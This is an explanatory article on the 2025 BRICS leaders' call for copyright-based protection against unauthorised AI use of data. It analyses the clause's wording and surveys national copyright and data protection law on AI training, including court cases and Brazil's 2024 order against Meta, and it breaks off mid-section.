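# The 2025 BRICS call for protection against unauthorised AI use of data

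## The Reuters report and the text the leaders adopted

On 6 July 2025 the news agency Reuters reported that the leaders of BRICS, a diplomatic group of large emerging economies, would call for protections against the unauthorised use of artificial intelligence (AI). The leaders were meeting that day in Rio de Janeiro, and Reuters had seen a draft of their statement. Paraguassu (2025), in *BRICS leaders to call for data protections against unauthorized AI use*, writes that the aim was to avoid excessive data collection and to allow "mechanisms for fair payment". Paraguassu ends the three-sentence story by noting that big technology firms, most of them in wealthy nations, have resisted calls to pay copyright fees for the material they train AI models on.

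The leaders issued the finished text the same evening, as Cardoso reported in *BRICS calls for open source for technology in a statement on AI* (2025). Its full title is the BRICS Leaders' Statement on the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence, shortened here to the Rio AI statement. It consists mainly of 21 headed paragraphs of non-binding guidelines, on subjects from the role of the United Nations to the skills of teachers. The call that Reuters reported is one sentence in the seventh paragraph. That sentence is about copyright, although a reader of the Reuters headline would expect it to be about data protection, the law on personal information. The leaders made copyright the remedy for both the data problem and the payment problem.

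### BRICS and the Rio summit

Jim O'Neill, chief economist at Goldman Sachs, coined the acronym BRIC in a 2001 research paper on the growth prospects of Brazil, Russia, India and China. The four countries formed a bloc in 2009, and South Africa joined in 2011. According to Reuters' *Factbox-The evolution of BRICS and its challenges today* (2026), Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates joined in 2024 and Indonesia in 2025, and together the members have over two fifths of the world's people and nearly a quarter of its economic output. They meet once a year under a rotating chair, which Brazil held in 2025 and India in 2026. BRICS also has ten partner countries, including Nigeria, Malaysia and Vietnam.

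That makes ten members, or eleven if Saudi Arabia is counted. BRICS invited the kingdom to join, and in the spring of 2025 the group's website listed it as a member. But Reuters' *Saudi Arabia sits on fence over Brics with eye on vital ties* (2025) cited two people with direct knowledge of Saudi policy who said the kingdom had not yet joined. One of them said it did not want to anger the United States while the two countries were negotiating. Brazil's foreign ministry referred Reuters' question about the listing to the Saudi government. Saudi Arabia did take part in the Rio summit, as Abdulaziz Sager of the Gulf Research Center noted in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The BRICS Summit 2025* (2025). More than a year later, DW's *India looks to steer BRICS away from anti-Western turn* (2026) still described its status as "somewhat ambiguous". It is therefore uncertain whether Saudi Arabia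 is one of the countries behind the call on AI.

By DW's count, six of the eleven heads of state, including Saudi Arabia's, stayed away from the summit. China sent its premier in place of President Xi Jinping, and Russia's President Vladimir Putin joined by video link. The group works by consensus but does not always reach it. Its foreign ministers met in the same city in April 2025 and failed to agree on a joint communiqué. A text that so many governments have to accept tends to keep wording they can all accept, which can leave it vague.

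### Training data, copyright and personal data

An AI model of the kind in dispute is stored as a very large file of numbers. To build one, a developer first gathers training data such as web pages, books, news articles, computer code, pictures and recordings. For a language model, software splits the text into short pieces and has the model predict each piece from the ones before it. The software then compares each prediction with the actual text and adjusts the numbers slightly to make later predictions more accurate. After trillions of pieces, the numbers capture enough of the patterns of language, and of what people have written about the world, for the model to answer a question or draft a letter.

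The developer must copy the works to do any of this, usually several times, and this copying is the first step that brings in copyright law. The resulting file is harder to classify. Models sometimes reproduce passages from their training data, although one cannot look up a given book in the file.

Copyright protects original expression, such as the words of an article, the notes of a song or the image in a photograph, but not the facts in the article or the style of the song. In most countries it arises as soon as someone creates the work, without registration, and lasts for decades after the author's death. Unless the law makes an exception, the owner can forbid others to copy the work or can charge them for permission. Lawyers speak of "right holders" rather than authors because the owner may be either the author or a publisher, studio or record company that has bought the rights.

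Personal data protection, by contrast, covers information about an identifiable person, such as an address, a medical diagnosis or a record of where someone's phone has been, regardless of who recorded it or whether it is original. A typical data protection law requires an organisation to have a legal ground, such as consent, for collecting the information, to keep to a stated purpose, and to let people see what it holds on them and have mistakes corrected. The aim is to give people control over what others know about them and do with that information, and it has little to do with payment.

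When a newspaper publishes an interview in which a nurse describes her own illness, the newspaper normally owns the copyright in the article, but the details of the illness are the nurse's personal data. If an AI company buys a licence from the newspaper, the nurse may still object to the use of her data. Copyright also covers the whole of a novel, which may contain no personal data.

### The draft and the adopted sentence

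Nobody appears to have published the draft that Reuters saw, and no story in English or Portuguese seems to have quoted it directly. The final wording can therefore be compared only with Paraguassu's paraphrase.

| | Paraguassu, on the draft | BRICS, as adopted |
|---|---|---|
| What the protection consists of | "data protections" (headline); "protections" (text) | "appropriate protection" of intellectual property rights, "in particular copyright" |
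| What it guards against | "unauthorized use of artificial intelligence" | "unauthorized AI use" |
| What it should prevent | "excessive data collection" | "exploitative data extraction and violation of privacy" |
| Payment | "mechanisms for fair payment" | "fair remuneration mechanisms" |

The elements come in the same order and the last row matches nearly word for word, so the draft was probably close to the sentence the leaders adopted. Where the columns differ, it is unclear whether diplomats changed the text that day or the reporter shortened it to fit three sentences. The best example is copyright, which is missing from Paraguassu's summary of the draft but appears two sentences later, in the remark about technology firms. She may have taken it from a draft that named copyright, or she may have added it herself as context.

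The adopted sentence, the copyright clause, repays a slow reading, because almost every phrase in it leaves something open.

The leaders call for "appropriate protection" without specifying how strong it should be. A government could call its law appropriate whether it lets developers copy works freely for computer analysis or requires consent for every work. Either would have some support in the text, since the preceding sentence refers to compliance with domestic legislation. The leaders are firmer in saying that protection "must be in place", but they do not say who must provide it.

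The clause covers all intellectual property, including patents, trade marks, designs, trade secrets and the rights of performers and record producers, which lawyers call related rights. With the words "in particular copyright", the leaders tied the clause to the dispute Paraguassu mentions between AI companies and the people who own the rights to books, journalism, music and pictures.

"Unauthorized AI use" in the leaders' text most naturally means the use of other people's protected works, by those who build or run AI systems, without the permission they need. Reporters have worded this misleadingly. Read literally, Paraguassu's "unauthorized use of artificial intelligence" would describe an employee who opens a chatbot against company rules. Cardoso, or the English translation of the story, described the worry as unauthorised use "of content generated by the technology", which would concern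 what models produce. Neither reading fits a sentence about protecting copyright. The leaders do not mention training here, and their phrase is broad enough to cover a chatbot that fetches a new article and summarises it for a user, which can happen long after training is over.

The final text refers to "exploitative data extraction", where Paraguassu has "excessive" instead of "exploitative". "Excessive" concerns how much data is collected, while "exploitative" concerns whether the terms are unfair. A company could take a small archive on exploitative terms or a vast one on fair terms. The leaders don't define "exploitative" or "extraction". "Data" also covers much more than copyright can protect, since it includes plain facts, measurements and records that no author created.

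The leaders' phrase "violation of privacy" has no counterpart in Paraguassu's story, although her headline would lead one to expect it. It is also the hardest part of the leaders' sentence to make sense of. They ask for protection of intellectual property in order to prevent violations of privacy, but the people whose privacy is at risk mostly don't own the intellectual property. The nurse in the example has no rights she could enforce, while her newspaper does and might be happy to sell them.

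A strong rule against unauthorised copying would still protect some private material, because people hold the copyright in their own letters, posts and holiday photographs. It might also discourage the wholesale copying of websites, which collects personal details along with everything else. But this protection is incidental, and it ends as soon as the right holder grants a licence. A government that wanted to protect privacy would start with data protection law, which the leaders mention in a separate paragraph of the statement, on data governance.

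The phrase "allowing for fair remuneration mechanisms" is attached to the leaders' call for protection, and it leaves room for payment arrangements without requiring developers to pay. The leaders do not specify who would pay, who would receive the money or what would count as fair. Paraguassu's paraphrase for Reuters preserved this distinction by also referring to allowing mechanisms rather than requiring payment. A hurried reader could still mistake either version for a demand that AI companies pay.

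The clause relies on intellectual property, chiefly copyright, to stop unfair taking of data, stop invasions of privacy and make payment possible. Copyright is well suited to payment, because an owner who can refuse permission can also set a price. It helps against unfair taking when the data taken is somebody's work, but it is poorly suited to protecting privacy.

### A paragraph about balance

The clause is the second of three sentences under a heading about a "balanced approach" to protecting intellectual property and safeguarding the public interest. In the first sentence, the leaders ask for a balance between "proprietary rights, transparency, and accountability" that would serve several aims, including the international transfer of technology. Technology transfer is a concern of developing countries, which have long argued that strong patents and copyrights keep useful knowledge expensive.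 The third sentence adds safeguards for accountability, including transparency about what goes into AI models and what comes out.

So the call for stronger protection directly follows a reminder that protection can go too far. The neighbouring paragraphs also favour wider access. The one before is about giving every country access to AI technology, and the one after encourages open-source development. The clause still stands, but a government that wanted to keep its copyright rules loose, for the sake of its AI industry or its universities, could quote the same paragraph as a government that wanted them tight.

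Other coverage of the day did not treat copyright as the statement's main subject. Cardoso, writing for Brazil's public news agency, Agência Brasil, led with open source and called copyright "another key concern". That story quotes the sentence about balance but omits the clause itself. D'Auria's account of the signing on the summit's own website, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*, does not mention copyright. It quotes Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, warning that AI must not become "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires".

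Lula's complaint and Paraguassu's remark about big technology firms in wealthy nations both reflect the view that a few rich companies take from everyone else. That view leaves out the large AI companies in China, a founding member of BRICS.

### Where the clause came from

Brazil had wanted a text on AI from the start of its year as chair. BRICS Brasil (2025), the chair's information service, listed AI governance among six priorities, alongside global health, trade and finance, climate change, peace and security, and the development of BRICS as an institution. In India Writes' *Expanded BRICS will play key role in global governance reforms*, a Brazilian envoy said the leaders would issue two short declarations, on climate finance and on AI, besides their usual long one, to make the group's position clear. This plan explains why AI had its own statement, but the sentence on copyright is explained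 by the culture ministers' earlier work.

The BRICS culture ministers met in Brasília on 26 May 2025, six weeks before the summit. The first section of their declaration (BRICS culture ministers, 2025) has copyright and artificial intelligence in its title, and it is more specific than anything the leaders later wrote. It covers related rights as well as copyright. The ministers stress the need for BRICS states to exchange experience on "remunerating or licensing" the use of protected content in the "mining, training and development of AI systems". They also call for a digital environment that "fairly remunerates creators, artists, authors and other rightsholders", and ask for training data that reflect linguistic and cultural diversity.

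Like Brazil, India pushed for this. Its culture minister, Gajendra Singh Shekhawat, called for ethical AI that respects intellectual property and fair pay for creators in his speech at the meeting, according to PTI's *Ethical AI stronger frameworks to combat trafficking of cultural property*.

According to BRICS Brasil, the main points that ministers approved during the year were also meant to go into the leaders' main declaration, and those on copyright and AI evidently did. The leaders adopted that declaration, BRICS's *Rio de Janeiro Declaration* (2025), at the same summit as the AI statement. Its general paragraph on AI does not mention copyright. The subject comes up much later, in paragraph 77, which is about cooperation between the members' intellectual property offices. There the leaders recognise the importance of working together to promote respect for intellectual property rights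 in the digital environment, "including for artificial intelligence training purposes", along with "fair remuneration to right holders". They add that this should respect the needs and priorities of developing countries, which could favour either right holders in those countries or start-ups there that don't want to pay them.

No public record shows who drafted the copyright clause in the AI statement, but timing and vocabulary support a fairly safe inference that it derives from the culture ministers' text. Fair remuneration appears in all three documents. The AI statement and the main declaration also share a nearly identical passage on the "misappropriation and misrepresentation of knowledge, heritage, and cultural values", which suggests that the drafters of one worked from the other.

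The call became stronger but less specific between the culture ministers' text in Brasília and the leaders' texts in Rio. The ministers had only stressed the need to exchange information, but they named licensing, training and the people they wanted to see paid. In the copyright clause of their AI statement, the leaders wrote that protection must be in place, without including any of those details. The main declaration does mention training and right holders, but there the leaders only "recognize the importance of collaborating on promoting respect", which creates no obligation. The culture ministers' text gives a clearer idea of the sort of payment BRICS governments had in mind.

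Privacy is the only element that does not come from the ministers' text, where the points on AI and copyright do not mention it. In the main BRICS declaration, the leaders cover individual privacy in paragraph 66, on data governance, and copyright and AI in paragraph 77, and neither paragraph mentions the other subject. The law ordinarily separates them in the same way. The leaders combined the two only in the AI statement, where they put both in one sentence and relied on copyright to protect privacy as well.

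## What makes an AI use of a work unauthorised

The BRICS leaders did not define "unauthorised", and lawyers use the word in two ways. In the looser sense, a use is unauthorised whenever the owner did not agree to it. Claims Journal's *Thomson Reuters Wins AI Copyright 'Fair Use' Ruling Against One-Time Competitor* (2025) describes fair use, the main American exception to copyright, as a principle that "allows the unauthorized use of copyright-protected works". If the leaders meant this, they were asking for protection even against legal copying, such as a reviewer's quotation from a novel.

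A stricter definition fits the copyright clause better, because the sentence before that clause refers to compliance with domestic legislation. Under this definition, an AI use of a work is unauthorised only if the law reserves that act to the right holder, no exception covers it, and the right holder has not given permission. Anyone may read a novel, because copyright does not reserve reading to the author. Copyright does reserve copying, but an exception for quotation allows a reviewer to copy a paragraph. A studio that wants to film the whole book needs permission, because no exception covers that use.

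It is hard to determine whether an AI use of a work is unauthorised, because copyright exceptions vary from country to country. A developer also makes several copies of a work, and only some of them may be lawful.

### Four answers in national law

Under an opt-in rule, ordinary copyright applies unchanged. The developer needs consent for each work, and silence counts as a refusal. Britain is close to this for commercial developers, because its exception for text and data mining (copying works so that a computer can analyse them) covers only non-commercial research.

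Under an opt-out rule, a right holder who does not object is treated as consenting. The European Union adopted such a rule in 2019, in Article 4 of its copyright directive. Anyone may copy "lawfully accessible" works for text and data mining, including for profit, unless the right holder has opted out. For material on the web, the opt-out should be in a form that software can read. *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* (Szpunar, 2026), by an adviser to the EU's highest court, quotes the directive's definition of mining: automated analysis that generates information such as "patterns, trends and correlations". The legislators wrote that definition before ChatGPT existed, and Europeans have argued ever since about whether it covers building a model that can write articles.

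Some countries have a copyright exception for data mining with no opt-out. Singapore's 2021 exception covers commercial developers, provided they have lawful access to the work. The owner cannot stop them by objecting or by banning the use in a contract.

*The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, argues that governments choosing between these rules must trade easier access to training data against direct benefits for its owners, and that no rule maximises both. Biga favours the opt-out as a compromise, provided that everyone knows what counts as a valid objection. Biga also points out, as right holders tend not to, that copyright still applies to what the finished system produces, even where developers may train on anything.

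The United States has no specific rule on mining. Its courts apply fair use, a general defence that a judge or jury assesses case by case by weighing four factors:

1. the purpose and character of the use, including whether it is commercial and whether it is "transformative", meaning that it does something new with the work;
2. the nature of the work, since a novel gets stronger protection than a list of facts;
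3. how much of the work the defendant took, and how important that part was;
4. the effect on the market for the work or on its value.

No single factor is decisive, and there is no formula for combining the factors. A developer therefore learns whether its copying was authorised only after it has copied the work and been sued.

### Collecting, storing and training

To build a model, a developer usually copies each work when fetching it, storing it in a dataset and running it through the training software. Courts mostly accept that these are copies in the legal sense, and the dispute is over whether a copyright exception covers them.

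In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup of the federal court in San Francisco considered the copying of books separately from their use in training AI models. Three authors had sued Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Anthropic had bought printed books in bulk, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown away the paper. It had also downloaded books from pirate libraries and kept them. *AI Copyright Law Shifts With Rulings and Settlements* (Mills, 2026) puts the number of these books at more than seven million. In June 2025 Alsup ruled that the scanning was fair use, because each digital copy replaced a paper one that Anthropic owned and the company did not pass the scans on. He also considered the training fair use because, in his view, learning from books to write something different was highly transformative, and the authors had not alleged that Claude gave users copies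 of their work.

Alsup ruled differently on the pirate library. Anthropic had wanted to keep the books permanently for any purpose that might come up, and he held that later training on some of them did not excuse taking them all. Anthropic then settled for $1.5 billion, so no appeal court reviewed his reasoning.

Two days after Alsup's ruling, Judge Vince Chhabria of the same court decided *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors had sued Meta over its Llama models, and they lost as well, but Chhabria expected that training without permission would often be illegal. He gave most weight to the fourth factor, reasoning that a model trained on books can help people flood the market with cheap competing books, even if none of them copies a line. The authors had barely argued this point and offered no useful evidence for it. They relied instead on Llama's ability to repeat short snippets and on the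 licence fees they could have charged. Chhabria called the second argument circular, since an author loses a fee only if the law entitled her to charge one.

Alsup had already rejected the flooding argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well would produce too many competing books. Two judges of the same court disagreed, within a week, on what may well be the decisive question for generative AI in the United States.

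American appeal courts had decided only one such case by the autumn of 2026, and it concerned a much simpler product. Ross Intelligence, a startup that has since closed, built a research tool that let lawyers type in a legal question and get back relevant passages from court opinions, according to TechSpot's *Training an AI on someone else's editorial work isn't fair use* (2026). Ross trained the tool on memos that drew on headnotes, the short summaries of legal points that editors write for Westlaw, a rival service owned by Thomson Reuters.

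In February 2025 Judge Stephanos Bibas found that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes, as Legal Tech Monitor's *Federal Judge Rules Legal Research Startup ROSS Infringed Westlaw’s Copyrights* (2025) reported. Two fair use factors favoured Ross, because headnotes are not very creative and its users never saw them. Ross lost on the others because its use was commercial and had much the same purpose as Westlaw's, and because a competing tool would damage Westlaw's market, which Bibas considered the most important point. He had changed his mind since 2023, when he largely refused to decide the case without a trial because the facts were in dispute, as Jenner & Block's *Use of Copyrighted Works in AI Training Is Not Fair Use* recounts.

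The Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit upheld the ruling on 29 September 2026. It was the first American appellate decision on AI training and fair use, according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Affirms Thomson Reuters' Westlaw AI Copyright Win*. But the judges called it an "ordinary copyright case", according to Law360's *3rd Circ. Calls Westlaw AI Fight 'Ordinary Copyright Case'*.

People on both sides dislike that description or want to extend it. *Fair Use Analysis in ‘Thomson Reuters’ Should Have Generative AI Defendants Worried* (Madigan, 2026), written for the Copyright Alliance, a group of right holders, treats the decision as a warning to the whole industry. *Third Circuit affirms in Thomson Reuters v. ROSS* (Authors Alliance, 2026) objects that the headnotes should never have had copyright protection. The objection rests on the merger doctrine, under which nobody can own a sentence if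 there are only a few ways to express its idea. A headnote that restates a judge's holding comes close to meeting that condition.

Madigan's side probably gets less from the case than it hopes. Before the hearing, Jahner (2026) noted in *First AI Copyright Appeal’s Reach Hinges on Market Impact Issue* that Ross's system did not generate text and that Ross competed with Thomson Reuters more directly than Anthropic, Meta or OpenAI compete with the people suing them. The Third Circuit's decisions also do not bind the California courts that heard the Anthropic and Meta cases. The case does establish, for the courts below the Third Circuit, that a developer can infringe copyright in training even if no protected sentence reaches a user.

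The same appeal court had reached the opposite result in April 2026, in a case about a website that republished, word for word, technical standards that lawmakers had written into building codes. The court thought this was probably fair use because the site was telling people what the law is. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit Probes Fair Use in Thomson Reuters v. Ross Intelligence* attributes the outcome to the standards body's failure to prove that the site had taken over its market. So publishing verbatim copies was probably lawful, even though copying that users never saw was not. Under fair use, evidence of market harm can matter more than how much of the copied text users see.

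In Europe, developers rely on the opt-out rule instead. A Hungarian case gave the EU's Court of Justice its first chance to rule on generative AI. Like Company, which runs several Hungarian news sites, sued Google, alleging that it had trained the models behind its chatbot Gemini on the company's articles and had repeated them in answers to users. The court's *Comunicado de prensa n.º 155/26* (2026) summarises the opinion of Szpunar, an Advocate General, one of the lawyers who advise the court before it decides. In the opinion, delivered on 3 November 2026, he advised the court to leave the training questions unanswered because nothing showed that Google had used these particular articles in training. For completeness, he added that the mining exception does, as a general rule, let developers train language models on protected works.

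That is an adviser's provisional view on a question he wanted the court to skip, and the judges need not follow it. Mezei, Kretschmer and colleagues (2026), in *Comment of the European Copyright Society on the request for preliminary ruling*, had also urged the court to be cautious with the case. If the judges agree with him on training, most AI training in the EU will be lawful unless the owner has objected, and disputes in practice will shift to what counts as an objection.

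### The finished model

If the finished model contains copies of the works, anyone who installs or sells it may be copying or distributing them. Otherwise, copyright places few limits on the model once training is over.

In November 2025, two courts ruled in opposite ways, within a week of each other, on what makes an AI use of a work unauthorised. In Munich, the collecting society GEMA, which licenses music for songwriters and publishers, sued OpenAI over the lyrics of nine well-known German songs. ChatGPT had reproduced the lyrics largely intact in response to simple requests. OpenAI argued that its models hold learned patterns and no stored texts, and that users are responsible for what they ask for. The regional court disagreed, holding that the lyrics were fixed in the model's parameters, even if only as probabilities, because anyone could retrieve them. It also held that the text and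 data mining exception did not protect OpenAI, because the exception covers copies made for analysis and the model had kept the lyrics themselves. This was a first-instance ruling, open to appeal.

In London, the picture agency Getty Images sued Stability AI, which makes the image generator Stable Diffusion. Getty dropped its main claim during the trial and, according to Tobitt (2025), admitted it had no evidence that the training had taken place in the United Kingdom. Its remaining claim was that the model was an "infringing copy", which British law forbids importing. Wilkins (2025), in *High Court decision on the Getty Images (US) Inc. and Others*, notes that the judge, Joanna Smith, accepted that something intangible, such as a file, can be an "article" under the statute. But she held that an infringing copy has to be a copy and, according to the law firm Ward Hadaway, found that Stable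 Diffusion did not store or reproduce Getty's photographs.

The two rulings differ partly because their facts differ. The Munich judges had evidence of ChatGPT reproducing the lyrics, while Smith found that the model in her case held no photographs. A judge could accept both rulings and say that a model is a copy only of the works it has memorised. That rule would be awkward, since the legal status of a single file would depend on which works somebody had managed to extract from it.

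Getty argues on appeal that an infringing copy need not contain the work at all. As Adde (2026) explains in *Getty Images v Stability AI*, the argument is that a model is an infringing copy if making it in Britain would have infringed copyright. Smith gave Getty permission to appeal because the issue has "potentially far-reaching ramifications for AI models" (quoted in Tobitt). The case reached the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*. If Getty wins, a developer could no longer avoid British copyright law simply by training a model abroad.

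### The answer a user sees

An output that repeats a protected text is the most familiar kind of copying, and the Munich court readily found that ChatGPT's reproduction of the lyrics was infringing. It held OpenAI responsible rather than the users, who had only asked simple questions.

The dispute in Like Company is less clear. A user had asked Gemini, then called Bard, to summarise a news article about a plan by the Hungarian singer Kozsó to put dolphins in Lake Balaton. REVERA's *EU Court to Consider Lawfulness of AI Training on Copyrighted Works* describes a detailed reply that included information from the publisher's work. Gemini can fetch current web pages and use them in its answers, so the article was not necessarily in its training data.

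Szpunar began from the rule that nobody owns the facts in an article. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, he would have national courts consider whether the chatbot accessed the article unlawfully, for instance by bypassing a paywall, and whether its answer merely relates the facts or reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the reader no longer needs the original. The company behind the chatbot is responsible if such copying is inherent in its business model or if it has not taken credible and effective steps to prevent it.

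A plain two-sentence report of Kozsó's dolphins would therefore be lawful even if it meant that nobody visited the publisher's page. That is hard on publishers, but otherwise the first newspaper to print a story would own it. Schrepel (2026), in *The first AI opinion and the bargaining position it assumes*, objects that Szpunar assumes publishers can bargain with companies like Google, though no competition authority has found this to be so. Publishers that cannot afford to refuse would gain little from a right to do so.

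### The three-step test

The Berne Convention, the main copyright treaty, lets governments make exceptions to authors' control over copying only if three conditions are all met. The exception must be limited to certain special cases, the copying must not conflict with a normal exploitation of the work, and it must not unreasonably prejudice the author's legitimate interests. The TRIPS agreement, the World Trade Organization's treaty on intellectual property, applies much the same test to all the exclusive rights in copyright. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa belong to both treaties.

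In 2000, a World Trade Organization panel found that a rule in American law failed the test. The rule let many bars, restaurants and shops play broadcast music without paying for it, and the European Communities complained. The panel decided that it covered too many businesses to be a "special case", because it applied to most of the country's bars and restaurants. The United States paid some compensation but kept the rule. Only a government can bring such a complaint, so an author or a newspaper has to persuade one to do so.

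A mining exception for AI has a clear purpose, which helps it at the first step, although it may cover nearly everything ever published. The second step is more difficult because AI companies already buy licences from some publishers. If selling such licences has become a normal way to earn money from an archive, a free exception would reduce that income. Developers reply with Chhabria's point that this argument is circular, since a market for licences exists only where the law requires permission.

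An opt-out eases the problem, because an owner who wants to sell licences can object first and then negotiate. In Szpunar's opinion, the EU's exception passes all three steps. *Generative AI and the scope of EU copyright law*, an academic analysis of the Hungarian case, gives more weight to the risk of AI outputs that substitute for the originals, and argues that courts should consider this when they apply the test. No international panel has ruled on AI training, so for now the treaties leave room for anything from strict opt-in to a fairly broad exception.

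### Hard cases

Suppose a developer buys a second-hand novel and scans it without the author's permission. Buying the book gives no right to copy the text, so the scan is unauthorised unless an exception covers it. Under Alsup's ruling, the scan is fair use, at least if the developer is a company that destroys the paper copy and does not share the file. In the EU, the developer could rely on the mining exception if the right holder had not opted out. In a strict opt-in country, the scan is unauthorised.

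If the novel comes from a pirate library, the EU exception is hard to invoke, because it applies only to works the developer can lawfully access. American law is not settled. Alsup treated downloading and keeping pirated books as a separate wrong. Chhabria considered Meta's downloads together with the training they were used for, and found both to be fair use on the evidence he had.

A news site can tell crawlers to stay out with a machine-readable text file called robots.txt. In the EU, a developer that ignores a valid reservation loses the exception, and its copying is unauthorised. It is debatable whether a general instruction to crawlers counts as a reservation against mining, which is why Biga asks for standard wording. In a country with no opt-out, the same file may have no effect on copyright. Szpunar's example of unlawful access was bypassing a paywall, which, unlike robots.txt, blocks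 access.

Free access to the site is not permission either. In another opinion later that month, on a Belgian law, Szpunar described a platform's reuse of an article already online as an "autonomous act" within the publisher's exclusive right, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026).

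Creators complain most about imitation of style, which the definition most clearly excludes. If a model writes a new story in the manner of a living novelist and reproduces none of her sentences, characters or plots, it has used nothing that her copyright protects, so her permission is not needed. She may still have a claim about the copying done in training, where Chhabria's flooding argument gives the imitation some weight as evidence of harm to her market. Other rights can also matter. Getty lost on copyright but won a limited victory on trade marks, because some early versions of Stable Diffusion produced images bearing something like its watermark.

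### A Brazilian archive, a foreign data centre and an Indian customer

Suppose a newspaper in São Paulo has put fifty years of articles online, free to read. Without the newspaper's agreement, a developer in Singapore uses a crawler to copy them all, trains a language model there and sells it to businesses in India.

There is no world copyright law for the BRICS call to invoke. Under the Berne Convention, each country protects foreign authors as it protects its own, and the law of the country where the owner seeks protection determines how far that protection goes. In practice, this means that copying is governed by the law of each country where it takes place.

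The crawler fetches the articles from a server in Brazil, but the copies are made on the developer's disks in Singapore. Singapore's law therefore governs that copying, and its data-mining exception probably covers it, since the articles were open to everyone. The newspaper could try to argue that part of the copying took place in Brazil, where its server sent the pages. Brazilian law may also decide whether the newspaper or its journalists own the articles. If the website's terms of use banned crawling, the newspaper could also claim breach of contract, though Singapore does not let a contract override the exception.

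Cleaning, storing and training all happen on the same machines, under the same law and with the same likely result. If the developer had rented a data centre in California, a court would have weighed the four factors of fair use. In Germany, a court would have checked whether the newspaper had opted out in a machine-readable form. The developer can choose the location, and the articles and the model would be the same in either place.

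If the developer sells the model in India, Indian law applies. India's Copyright Act lets owners act against people who import or sell infringing copies, which for a text means reproductions made or imported in breach of the Act. An Indian judge would have to decide whether the model is a reproduction of the archive. Under the Munich court's reasoning, the model reproduces any articles the newspaper can extract from it. The newspaper would lose on Smith's reasoning in London, because a model that stores no articles is not a copy of them. The developer might also keep the model in Singapore and sell only online access, in which case no copy of the model would enter India.

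The model's answers do reach India in every version. If the model gives a customer in Mumbai three paragraphs of a 1987 article word for word, the newspaper can rely on Indian copyright law as an Indian paper could. If the model states the article's facts in different words, the newspaper probably has nothing to sue over, however useful its archive was in training.

So the newspaper may well have a good claim over three paragraphs but none against the copying of fifty years of its work. The BRICS leaders' clause does not change this, because they did not say which country's protection applies when the copying, training and sale happen in different countries. Even if Brazil and India adopted strict opt-in rules, the training would have taken place under the law of Singapore, which is not a BRICS member.

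A country that buys AI models could address training done abroad by attaching conditions to the models' sale. Getty argued in London for treating an imported model as if its developer had trained it in Britain, which would have this effect. The EU's AI Act instead requires companies that sell general-purpose models in the EU to have a policy for respecting European opt-outs, and this requirement is meant to apply wherever they train. Governments would have to write such a rule into their own laws or agree on it in a treaty, and the BRICS leaders proposed neither in the clause.

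## Exploitative data extraction and privacy

The copyright clause does not define "exploitative data extraction", and the phrase has no settled legal meaning. It could mean that a company collects more personal data than it needs, uses people's data without a legal basis, or profits from a foreign country's data while that country gets little in return. A company might do any one of these without the other two, so each needs its own test.

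### More data than the purpose needs

Under the data protection rule of data minimisation, an organisation must state a purpose and may then collect only the data that purpose requires. It breaks the rule if it could have done the same job with less data. A weather app only needs to know which city its user is in, so logging her exact position every minute would break the rule.

This reading is closest to Reuters' paraphrase of the draft, "excessive data collection", and members' laws support it. Brazilian and South African law rule out data that are excessive for the purpose, China forbids excessive collection, and India limits consent to the data needed for a stated purpose. In 2022 China's internet regulator fined Didi, a ride-hailing company, about 8 billion yuan ($1.2 billion), partly for collecting 107 million records of passengers' faces.

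The test is harder to apply to AI training. A developer of a general-purpose model can argue that almost any text or picture helps a little, so no amount is excessive. A regulator can respond by rejecting such a broad purpose. Brazil's data protection authority, the ANPD, did this in a 2024 decision on the social network X. According to Brownpipe's company blog, X's terms allowed it to use people's data "for any purpose", and the ANPD ordered X to define its purposes and exclude data from private accounts from AI training.

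### Data taken without a lawful basis

In Brazil, every use of personal data, however small, needs one of the legal grounds in the General Data Protection Law of 2018 (LGPD). Consent is one of them, but a developer would have to ask millions of people for it, so AI companies tend to rely on "legitimate interest" instead. *O caso ANPD v. Meta*, by Lima and Augustini, gives three conditions for using this ground: the company or someone else has a legitimate interest, the use is necessary to serve that interest, and the person's fundamental rights do not outweigh it. The LGPD does not allow this ground for sensitive data, such as data on health, religion, political opinion or sexual life.

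The data protection laws of Brazil, India, China and South Africa differ on how freely information on a public web page can be used.

| Law | Personal data that is already public |
|---|---|
| Brazil, LGPD (2018) | No consent needed for data that people have plainly made public themselves, but their rights still apply, and a new use needs a legitimate and specific purpose |
| India, Digital Personal Data Protection Act (2023) | The Act does not apply to data that people have published themselves, or that someone had a legal duty to publish |
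| China, Personal Information Protection Law (2021) | Companies may use lawfully public data within a reasonable scope unless the person refuses, but need consent if the use affects her seriously |
| South Africa, Protection of Personal Information Act (2013) | Companies may collect data from public records, or data that people have deliberately made public, without going to the person, but still need a lawful ground |

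The rules for copying a public blog that a woman writes under her own name differ by country. In India, a developer can copy what she writes about herself without breaking the data protection law, and the Act gives almost exactly this case as an illustration. A photograph of her that a friend posts is different, because she did not publish it. In China, the developer may copy the blog within reason until she objects. In Brazil and South Africa, the developer needs a lawful ground from the start. If "exploitative" means "without a lawful basis", the same copying can be exploitative in Brazil but not in India.

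India's law is also the newest in practice. The government only issued the rules for applying it in November 2025 and gave organisations 18 months to comply with most of it.

### Brazil's order against Meta

In 2024 the ANPD applied these ideas to AI training in a case against Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. On 22 May that year Meta changed its privacy policy worldwide to let it train its generative AI on users' posts, photographs and videos, but not their private messages. It told users in the European Union by email and through its apps, but in Brazil, where Facebook had 102 million active users, it only updated its online privacy centre. Meta suspended the European plan on 14 June after the Irish regulator objected, while the Brazilian policy was due to take effect on 26 June. The Brazilian consumer group IDEC asked the ANPD to step in.

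On 2 July the authority ordered Meta to stop immediately. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Processing of Personal Data for AI Training in Brazil* lists four grounds for the order, each a probable breach that the authority had yet to investigate fully.

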